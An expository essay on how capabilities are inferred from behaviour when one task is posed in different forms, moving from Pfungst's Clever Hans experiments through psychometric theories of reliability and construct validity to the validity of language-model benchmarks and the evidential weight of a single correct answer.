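# Inferring an underlying capability from behaviour when the same task is presented in different forms

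## Tasks, forms of presentation and underlying capabilities

Nobody can directly observe what a person, an animal or a computer program is able to do. Teachers, psychologists and the engineers who test AI systems infer it from behaviour, usually answers to questions. This is difficult when the answers change with how the question is presented. A pupil may work out a percentage on paper but fail the same calculation in a word problem. A language model (an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts) may pick the right option from a list but write a wrong number when asked the same question without the list. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, have studied this problem for over a century, and survey researchers and psychiatrists face their own versions of it. People who evaluate language models now borrow many of the same arguments and statistics.

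### Clever Hans

In an early and unusually well documented case, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping with its right forefoot. Asked for the sum of two fifths and one half, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. Hans also seemed to read German, tell the time and know the calendar, and experienced educators judged the horse to be at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Von Osten took no fee, and Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made ordinary fraud seem unlikely. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none.

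Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments that settled the question. Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when no person present could see the number, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. Pfungst also tested sums. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the sums with the total known to them, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

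Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together so that nobody could blame the failures on fatigue. This didn't rule out another excuse that visitors to the courtyard had already heard, which was that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. So Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which the questioner was certainly out of sight, and in 89% of the 56 in which Hans could see him. Hans responded accurately up to three and a half metres from the questioner and got nothing right beyond four and a half.

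The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected count, they unintentionally jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Pfungst knew the answer was 7, so contempt for questioners who didn't know the answer could not explain the result.

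Hans's remarkable ability was detecting movements that a circus manager had missed, not arithmetic. The sums were equally hard whether or not the questioner knew the total, and a spectator would have seen no difference between the two situations. Only a deliberate change in how the questions were presented revealed which ability the horse was using.

### The vocabulary, with one example

Definitions are easier to give with a plain example, such as calculating 15% of 80. The answer is 12, and a tester can ask for it in several ways.

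| Form | What the test taker sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 15% × 80 = ? | A written number |
| Shopping problem | A coat costs $80. The shop takes 15% off. How many dollars does the buyer save? | A written number |
| Bar chart | A chart of monthly sales in which the bar for March reaches 80, with the question "What is 15% of the March figure?" | A written number |
| Multiple choice | What is 15% of 80? (a) 12 (b) 65 (c) 68 (d) 95 | A letter |

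The *task* is the problem itself, apart from how it is worded or drawn. In the table, the task is finding 15% of 80. A *form* is one way of presenting the task and collecting the answer, and each row of the table is a form. An *item* is a single question as it appears on a test, so the table contains four items built on one task.

Test publishers use "form" more narrowly. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a test form as a whole set of items built to a specification, and alternate forms as versions that people treat as interchangeable because they measure the same thing in the same way. The symbols and the bar chart are not alternate forms in that sense. They might become so if someone showed that it makes no difference which one a pupil gets, but that seems unlikely, since one of them involves reading a chart.

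A *score* is the number that marking produces. For one item it is usually 1 or 0, and for a test it is often the total or the percentage correct. The *construct* is the attribute the test is meant to measure, such as skill with percentages. When the construct is something a person or system can do, it is a *capability*. Their *performance* is what they did on a given occasion.

A *latent variable* is easy to confuse with a construct. Suppose 200 pupils answer 20 percentage items, and those who get one item right tend to get the others right too. A statistician can account for this pattern with a model that gives each pupil one unobserved number, the latent variable, and makes the chance of a right answer rise with it. The model may fit well even if the number mostly tracks how fast the pupils read. Calling the number "skill with percentages" is a claim about what it means, and good fit alone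 does not establish that claim.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, starts from a simple equation:

X = T + E

X is the score a person actually got, T is their "true score" and E is random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores across people that comes from true scores, or Var(T) / Var(X). If true scores in a class have a variance of 8 and random error adds 2, the reliability is 8/10, or 0.8.

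NCME defines a person's "true score" as the average they would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel forms of the same test. The phrase is misleading, because a pupil who calculates well but reads charts badly has a low true score on a test made of bar charts, and giving more bar charts will only measure that low score more precisely. When the forms do differ, how to treat the differences depends on what the tester wants to generalise about. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter in the American testing profession's 2014 standards, treats random differences between alternate forms as error when the tasks are a sample from a larger domain of similar tasks. That is sensible for a school that wants one mark per pupil, but someone who wants to know why a pupil passes with symbols and fails with charts needs to study the difference itself.

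NCME describes *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. A test is therefore never valid or invalid on its own, and the same score can support one interpretation but not another. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Hans illustrates reliability without validity. When von Osten asked the questions, roughly 90% of the taps were right throughout Pfungst's experiments, which is steady enough for many purposes. Those scores are rather good evidence of sensitivity to movement but worthless as a measure of arithmetic, and more trials of the same kind would not have helped.

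### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the best-known account of the gap between ability and behaviour in 1965, writing about language. Someone who speaks English fluently still makes slips and loses the thread of long sentences, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't know English grammar. According to Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), cognitive scientists now use "competence" to mean the internal knowledge behind a capacity and "performance" to mean the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. People who test AI systems usually call competence "capability".

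A person can succeed at a task without the underlying capability, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with one student who cheats on a test and gets the answers right without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. In the percentage example, a pupil who has never heard of percentages has a one in four chance of picking 12 from the list by guessing blindly. A pupil who could do the sum in their head may misread the March bar as 85, answer 12.75, and lose the mark. If the first pupil guesses correctly and the marker records only right or wrong, the first pupil scores 1 and the second scores 0, which ranks them in the wrong order.

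Hans is like the cheating student, although the horse had no idea that it was cheating. Von Osten kept trying to treat Hans as the anxious student. He blamed failed trials on the horse's various supposed moods, the kind of explanation a teacher would readily accept for a nervous child. Because the distinction allows both explanations, someone has to change the conditions, as Pfungst did, to find out which is right in a given case.

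The usual definition of competence is hard to apply to a machine because it refers to knowledge. Whether language models know anything is disputed, and a tester using that definition would have to settle the dispute first. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define performance and competence without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a normative standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. When the task is to find 15% of 80, the standard comes from arithmetic, so 12 meets it and 12.75 does not, whether a child or a computer produced the number.

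By "fair" conditions, Millière and Rathkopf mean those in which the mechanisms behind the capability can operate unimpeded by auxiliary factors, which are influences on the result that are not part of the capability. They also mean to exclude luck. In their example, the right answers to a test happen to be very common words in the model's training text, so the model would tend to produce them anyway.

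This definition is workable, but it requires testers to decide in advance what the capability includes. If the capability is calculating percentages, reading the height of a bar is an extra burden. If it is making sense of sales reports, chart reading is part of it, and a test without charts would leave out something that matters. So two testers can agree on what the pupil or the model did in giving a wrong answer to the bar chart item, but disagree about whether the test was fair.

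### How language models are tested

An evaluator puts an item into a *prompt*, the text given to the model, usually along with instructions such as "Reply with a number only." The model generates an answer, and a program or a person scores it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. Different groups can run it on different models and compare the results. The most common summary is accuracy, the proportion of items answered correctly.

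Testing a language model involves choosing which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the full set of such choices the evaluation protocol. Some tests are multiple choice, while others are open-ended, with many acceptable answers. A second language model often scores the open-ended ones using a written marking scheme.

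*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 81.3% of them used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. In exact matching, a program compares the model's answer with a stored one and accepts only an identical string, so if the stored answer is "12", it marks "$12.00" wrong.

The scoring rule is thus part of the form, and it can greatly affect measured accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report an example from their own software. Five small models averaged between 71% and 90% on a multiple-choice science benchmark with ordinary prompts, but between 10% and 20% when asked to reason step by step before answering. The program looked for the correct letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and the reasoning had moved it elsewhere. Changing only the scorer recovered most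 of the lost accuracy.

An evaluator could put every item to a model in several forms, as in the table above, but few do. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues observed in *State of What Art?* (2024) that benchmarks typically rely on a single instruction template for each task. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues made a similar point in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) about public leaderboards such as Stanford's HELM, which usually test all models with one fixed prompt set-up. Karmakar and Chatterjee still call single-prompt accuracy the dominant way to benchmark language models.

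There are decent reasons to present each task in only one form. If two models get different prompts, a difference in their scores might come from the prompts. *STEM* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way of ranking models, uses standard templates throughout to reduce the variability that prompt design causes. A fixed form can also make answers easier to mark. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) numbers the options in its prompt and has the model reply with a number, so that checking the answer is straightforward. Using more forms also takes more queries, since five forms of a 1,000-item benchmark require 5,000 queries for every model. When Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks, they ended up with 6.5 million instances.

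Examiners standardise tests for people by giving every candidate the same instructions and conditions, so that they can compare candidates. The International Network applies this reasoning to scoring and wants the criteria and graders to stay the same across models, but it is less strict about prompts. An evaluator who wants to find out how well a particular prompt works should hold it constant. Finding out what a model is capable of may require adapting the prompt to the model, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

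## What a capability claim says, and when a test of it is valid

A claim that a language model can calculate percentages goes beyond any reported score, because it also covers problems nobody has given the model and prompts nobody has tried. Its truth therefore depends on what the model would do as well as on what it has done. A tester has to settle what the claim means before deciding whether a particular test supports it.

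### Succeeding when it tries

Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have held that a person is able to do something if trying would lead them to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to language models. They first show where simpler definitions fail, using the example of a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

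Harding and Sharadin think that people in machine learning work with a definition of capability that is too generous. Under a definition like this, Kevin can spot forgeries if there is some setting in which he gets most vases right. He has to get most of them right because he could judge one vase correctly by luck. One suitable setting is enough because he may have the capability but do badly in a dim room, where he just needs a lamp. But Kevin could also meet this definition by remembering which vases were fakes, or by sorting them by condition when the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. A language model can also be right by coincidence, as when a model instructed "Whatever I ask, output 57" is asked for 23 + 34.

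Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional about trying. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to, across many problems of the relevant kind. Background conditions are everything about the test apart from the model and the problem, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each word of the answer from the model's predictions.

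Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, though they don't insist on the word, which sounds wrong for a computer program. They suggest checking whether the answer changes when something relevant to the problem changes, and stays the same when only something irrelevant does. A model that is calculating 15% of 80 should switch from 12 to 9 when 80 becomes 60, but should still answer 12 when "What is 15% of 80?" becomes "Find fifteen per cent of 80." The model that always outputs 57 isn't adding, because it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24.

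A pupil can attempt a percentage calculation and get it wrong. One who finds 10% of 80, halves it to get the other 5%, and then adds 8 and 4 to make 13 was clearly working out a percentage. But a pupil can also pass the check without calculating a percentage at all. Suppose a pupil subtracts 15 from 80 and answers 65. When 80 becomes 60, this pupil's answer becomes 45, and when only the wording changes, it stays the same, so the pupil passes both parts of the check. To catch this, someone has to think of subtraction as a rival explanation and notice that it would give 45 where a percentage calculation would give 9.

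Harding and Sharadin say that ruling out a rival explanation requires finding changes to the input for which the two explanations predict different behaviour. They don't claim that their check always works. In translation, for example, any change to the input may affect the correct output, so there is nothing harmless to change. Behavioural checks also can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same answer to every input. Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a stored table.

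To use the definition, an evaluator runs many problems under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and looks for conditions in which the rest are reliably right. Discarding refusals makes sense because a model that developers have trained to decline requests for hate speech doesn't show, by declining, that it would be bad at writing it. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how well it would do if it tried.

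But discarding responses that don't count as attempts can also hide real failures. If subtraction doesn't count as an attempt at a percentage, a pupil who subtracts on nine items and calculates the percentage correctly on the tenth has a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a very narrow range of problems, but they give no threshold, so the tester has to judge how narrow is too narrow.

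### Percentages at a market stall

Imagine a stallholder who can take 15% off an $80 coat in her head while the customer waits. She gets nearly all such discounts right, but gets most of the same sums wrong on paper. Can she work out percentages?

She probably can on Harding and Sharadin's definition, because one setting in which she reliably succeeds is enough. Her failures on paper show that the capability is hard to bring out in some settings, not that she lacks it.

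It does matter which sums come up at the stall. If she only ever takes 10%, 20% or 50% off a dozen regular prices, she may have memorised the results. A customer could find out by asking for 15% off something that costs $83. If she can't work it out, she is like Kevin when he works for an auctioneer who only handles vases Kevin has seen before. Kevin does that job well, and Harding and Sharadin would credit him with a capability specific to that environment, though he can't spot forgeries in general.

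To test a claim about one environment, the tester has to work out which problems come up there and how often, which background conditions can vary, and which changes to the input could really happen. For instance, users of a website's chatbot can reword their prompts, but only the developer can change how the system picks words. The stallholder may be able to work out discounts at her stall but not percentages on a written invoice. These two claims are consistent because they are about different circumstances. An employer hiring someone for the till and an examining board certifying arithmetic should each say which circumstances they mean.

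Help also makes it harder to infer a capability from right answers. If a card taped to the till lists all the discounts, the stallholder's right answers may come from the card. If we swap in a card with mistakes on it and her answers go wrong too, she was reading and not calculating. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer. It is less clear whether a calculator counts as help or as part of what is being tested. They define the model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, and treat everything else as background, but they call this choice largely conventional. They also suggest that anything that stays the same in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. By that rule, a calculator that never leaves the till is part of the system under test, which seems right if the question is whether customers will pay the correct price.

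A well-known objection to this kind of definition concerns people who cannot try. Suppose someone knows how to calculate percentages but panics so badly at the word "percentage" that they never try. It may be true that they would succeed if they tried, but it seems odd to say that they can do it. Harding and Sharadin see the same problem in a hypothetical model whose training ensures that it never tries to produce hate speech. They mention a repair from the earlier literature, which adds the requirement that the person could actually attempt something that would lead to success. The person who panics might manage the calculation if a customer instead asked for 15 cents off every dollar.

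All of this assumes that the tester has picked suitable problems and a suitable way of marking them. Harding and Sharadin point out that this choice can go wrong. Testing Kevin on Yuan vases, for example, is informative about his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers intend, and psychologists have given three influential accounts of it.

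### Cronbach and Meehl: a place in a network

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can easily check it by comparing their scores with how well they later do the job. But a test of anxiety has no single outcome that everyone would accept as the standard, and a supposed standard may be no better than the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

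Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to define a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. Explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and at least some of those laws must involve observations.

Their hypothetical example uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That would fit a test of anxiety, but also a test of academic ambition. Further studies find that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair students' thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. We would expect this pattern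 from a test of anxiety but not from a test of ambition.

On this account, two procedures can measure the same thing without resembling each other. Physicists can't measure the temperature of the sun the way they measure the temperature of a gas in a room, but their theory connects both procedures to one quantity. Likewise, a bar chart item and a shopping problem would measure the same skill if scores on both related to other things as the theory of that skill predicts. For instance, both scores should rise after lessons on percentages and predict who can compare two loans. So the tester needs a theory as well as several forms of the task. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to predictions about similar ones.

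Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to put rough limits on it. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with solving practical puzzles in a laboratory, which takes some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. Creativity would account for between 36% and 84% of the variance, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid.

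When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. If pupils' bar chart scores don't improve after a course on percentages, the charts may test something else, or the course may have been bad. Cronbach and Meehl call the choice of what to revise a gamble, and they require any revision to be tested on new data.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom, whose causal account is described below, objects that psychological networks are too loose to identify anything. Suppose we know only that skill with percentages increases with schooling and correlates with arithmetic marks. The same is true of diligence and reading speed, so the network doesn't identify a single construct. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were vague and argued that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. That argument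 is fair for a young science, but Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have since used networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Messick and Kane: support for an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl also remarked that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, developed this idea into an account in which validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from scores and how they use them. Messick thought that people judging validity should also consider the consequences of using the scores. NCME's definition of validity and the 2014 standards of the American testing profession belong to this tradition. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, describes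 the standards as widely considered among the most authoritative in the social sciences.

In Kane's version, validation is an argument in which the tester has to spell out the steps from score to conclusion and support the doubtful ones. Suppose a school uses a bar chart test to choose pupils for extra lessons on percentages. It assumes that the marking was right, that pupils would score about the same on other bar charts, that low scorers are weak at percentages and not just at reading charts, and that extra lessons would help them. The school could check whether reading charts is the problem by giving the same pupils the same sums in symbols. A company looking for people who can make sense of sales reports wouldn't need that check. So how many forms a tester needs, and which ones, depends on how the scores will be used.

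Critics, including Borsboom, complain that this makes validity extremely broad. If the ethics of using a test count towards its validity, a school could make the test less valid by misusing the results, even though the test would still measure what it measured before.

An interpretation can also be well supported but false. When the commission found no tricks in September 1904, people in Berlin had fairly good evidence that Hans could do arithmetic. A defender of the interpretive account can rightly say that the support was weaker than it looked, because nobody had yet tested Hans with questions whose answers no one present knew. But this means that a new experiment can change the validity of an interpretation even if the horse and the questions stay the same. People who think of validity as a fact about what a test measures find this hard to accept.

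### Leaving things out and letting things in

Messick also described two threats worth checking for, whichever account one prefers. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when people's scores differ because of something outside it. Cronbach and Meehl had already collected examples of irrelevant influences, including a test of interpreting data that was supposed to measure reasoning but also strongly reflected people's tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true" whatever the question.

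A single form of the percentage task can have both problems. Suppose a test has 20 bar charts, and every item asks for 10%, 15% or 20% of the height of a bar. A pupil can get full marks by knowing how to take a tenth of a number and then double it or add half of it. No item involves a percentage increase, or working back from a sale price of $68 to the original $80, so the test underrepresents skill with percentages. Pupils who calculate well can also lose marks by misreading the bars, which is unrelated to that skill.

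More items of the same kind won't help much. Suppose the variance of the scores is 10, of which 2 is random error, 5 comes from differences in skill with percentages and 3 from differences in chart reading, and the two skills are unrelated. The reliability is (5 + 3) / 10, or 0.8, but only half of the variance reflects the skill that the school cares about. If the school keeps adding bar charts and averages the results, the random error approaches zero and the reliability approaches 1, but the share of the variance that reflects skill with percentages approaches only 5/8. The test also still leaves out everything it left out before, because the new charts ask for the same three percentages.

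Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Word problems about sale prices would cover more of the construct, but they would favour pupils who read well. Plain symbols require no reading or charts, but they don't test whether pupils notice that a situation calls for a percentage. This is one practical reason to use several forms, since their irrelevant demands differ and each can cover something another leaves out.

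Irrelevant influences can make a test too easy as well as too hard. In the multiple-choice form, the options were 12, 65, 68 and 95. Only 12 is less than half of 80, so a pupil who knows only that 15% is a small part will choose correctly.

### Borsboom: an attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), gave a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature is real and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. Their paper *Validity and Truth* states that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute. On this view, Hans's taps never measured arithmetic, even if people in 1904 had good reason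 to believe they did.

A researcher who accepts this definition should study how the attribute produces the score, as Pfungst did when he traced Hans's correct answers to their actual cause. When a test has several forms, the natural approach is to change one thing and see which scores move. Lessons on percentages should raise a class's scores on all four forms of the percentage task, while later lessons on reading charts should raise only the bar chart scores. Agreement between forms is much weaker evidence, since scores on a shopping problem and a chart with a written question might correlate just because both require reading.

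Cronbach and Meehl recommended experiments too. In their example, coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, which suggests that the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. But they treat the result of an experiment as one more piece of evidence about the network, whereas Borsboom and colleagues hold that validity consists of causation.

The definition is demanding because someone has to show that the attribute exists. "Skill with percentages" might just be a name for several separate tricks, such as halving, taking a tenth and remembering that 25% is a quarter, with no single thing that some pupils have more of than others. Then no test could validly measure it, although teachers would still find the scores useful. The definition is also lenient, because it doesn't require the attribute to be the only thing that affects the scores. The bar chart test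 meets it equally well for skill with percentages and for chart reading. A defender can reply that what a test measures and how well it does so are separate questions. That distinction is reasonable, but anyone choosing a test needs answers to both, and Messick's threats mostly concern how well a test measures something.

### Which account suits language models?

Psychologists developed all three accounts with people in mind. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's is the best of the three for large language models (LLMs).

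The main argument against the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, over and above behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. For people, there is at least a plausible connection to mechanisms in the brain. Freiesleben considers several ways in which a supporter of the causal account might respond:

- Researchers could look inside the model. If they found the components that produce good reasoning, the attribute would exist in Borsboom's sense. Freiesleben answers that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, and nothing yet for a capability as broad as reasoning.
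- Supporters could accept that models may have no such attribute and conclude that nobody should talk about measuring their capabilities. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people to describe and predict what models do.
- They could say that a model's capability simply is its behaviour. But a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on tasks about other people's beliefs. Without causes, all that remains is a set of associations, which is roughly what Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

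Freiesleben criticises the interpretive account for giving researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Borsboom objects that networks are too loose, but Freiesleben suggests that the problem may be how psychologists have used them. Running another benchmark on the same models is much easier than getting the same people to sit dozens of tests.

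In practice, researchers would draw the network before writing any test items. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which puts narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning, and check whether many models' scores are related as the theory predicts. For example, models with high reasoning scores should tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence should be unrelated to reasoning.

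Some studies suggest that models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which doesn't fit the theory of human minds. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory doesn't apply to language models. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because the people who design them are only beginning to adopt rigorous methods of validation. Starting there is sensible, but if researchers keep replacing benchmarks until the results match the theory, the match will no longer be evidence that the theory is true of models. Revising the network also has a drawback, since on this account it changes what "reasoning" means.

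Borsboom's strongest reply is that correlations are not enough, however large. Freiesleben concedes that a good fit with the network doesn't prove that any attribute causes the scores, but argues that a real cause would produce systematic correlations, so the fit is at least necessary. But the correlations between benchmarks may not be specific enough for this to help much. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one. When nearly all benchmarks correlate, the expected correlation between reasoning and working memory is easy to find, so it does little to show that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular.

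The best choice probably depends on how broad the capability is. Researchers have studied the mechanism models use to add numbers, so they can already investigate causal claims about simple arithmetic. Nobody can yet do the same for reasoning in general, but Freiesleben's procedure at least gives researchers a way to proceed in the meantime. However, a benchmark that passes measures reasoning only as that particular network defines it, and a researcher with a different network may mean something else by the word.

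### What benchmark authors do in practice

Most existing benchmarks fall well short of what any of these accounts requires. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its main results on validity are listed below.

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Authors define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
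| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| All items come from readily available data | 12.3% of benchmarks |
| Some items come from readily available data | A further 27.0% |
| Authors present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| Authors compare the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% of benchmarks |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks |

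Together, the figures on definitions mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. This is especially a problem on Cronbach and Meehl's account, since two people who mean different things by "reasoning" can't validate the same test of it. The 53.4% is also less encouraging than it looks, because the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only about a third of the papers compared their benchmarks with similar ones, as a network would require.

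These percentages are approximate. One expert did the main review of each paper. When the team had 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

The review gives examples of both of Messick's threats. Using whatever data is available can lead to underrepresentation. The reviewers' example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made from these questions would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. Irrelevant variance can come from the required format of the answer. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models have to reply in a particular structure, which can be difficult in itself. The reviewers recommend testing that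 skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't lower a model's mathematics score.

The reviewers also examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. GSM8K's creators wanted to study reasoning and attributed the benchmark's difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. They recognised that arithmetic slips could distort the results, so they gave their own model a calculator. The reviewers would prefer a benchmark that handles such slips for every model, perhaps by accepting an expression such as 0.15 × 80 and having the scoring program evaluate it. They would also add reworded versions of the questions and measure how much of the difficulty comes from reading. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some had seen the original questions in training. The reviewers still consider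 GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are less comfortable with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

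## What a correct answer supports

Suppose a pupil writes that 15% of 80 is 12, and the teacher concludes that the pupil can calculate percentages. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The pupil's answer was right.
2. A pupil who couldn't calculate percentages would probably have got it wrong.
3. So this pupil can probably calculate percentages.

Marking the answer settles the first premise. The second is harder to settle because it concerns how often pupils who lack the capability get the item right, and this pupil's paper does not show that.

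The conclusion also depends on how common the capability is. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 five-year-olds, 20 can calculate percentages and answer the item correctly. Of the other 1,980, 5% (99 children) also answer correctly, by luck or otherwise. Only 20 of the 119 correct answers, about 17%, therefore come from children with the capability, even though the second premise is true of this group.

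### How much one right answer adds

Statisticians measure the strength of this kind of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. Here it is the probability of a right answer if the pupil has the capability, divided by the probability of a right answer if the pupil lacks it.

Suppose the teacher's prior probability that the pupil has the capability is 0.5. A pupil who has it gets the item right 95% of the time. There is a 0.6 probability that this form of the item has a shortcut, which would let a pupil who lacks the capability also succeed 95% of the time. Without a shortcut, that pupil gets the item wrong.

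P(right | capability) = 0.95

P(right | no capability) = 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

Likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.57 = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

A right answer multiplies the odds by this ratio, which raises them from 1:1 to 1.67:1. The probability rises from 0.5 to 1.67 / 2.67, or 0.625, so the teacher has learned only a little.

If the shortcut works as reliably as the capability, the 95% cancels out. What a correct answer supports then depends on how likely the shortcut is, not on how reliably capable pupils succeed.

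| Probability that the form has a shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the capability after one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

The prior also matters. If the teacher had started at 0.1 instead of 0.5, a right answer with a ratio of 1.67 would only have raised the probability to about 0.16. A second question in the same form might not help, since the same shortcut could work again.

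### Being right for another reason

Blind guessing is the easiest alternative explanation to quantify. With four options, a pupil who guesses is right 25% of the time. If a pupil who has the capability is right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.25, or 3.8, and one right answer raises the probability that the pupil has the capability from a prior of 0.5 to 0.79. A written answer is much harder to guess.

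But test takers often do better than blind guessing. In the earlier multiple-choice item, a pupil who couldn't calculate percentages could still choose 12 because it was the only small option. For that pupil, the second premise is false and the likelihood ratio is about 1. A tester who suspects this can change the options to 8, 12, 16 and 20 and see whether the pupil still chooses 12.

A test taker may also have seen the item before. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which discusses a benchmark of programming problems, describes evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Some of the problem descriptions leave out information needed to pass the tests, and a model that remembers the problem may have that information. On such an item, a weaker programmer who remembers the problem can beat a stronger one who hasn't seen it. OpenAI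 stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

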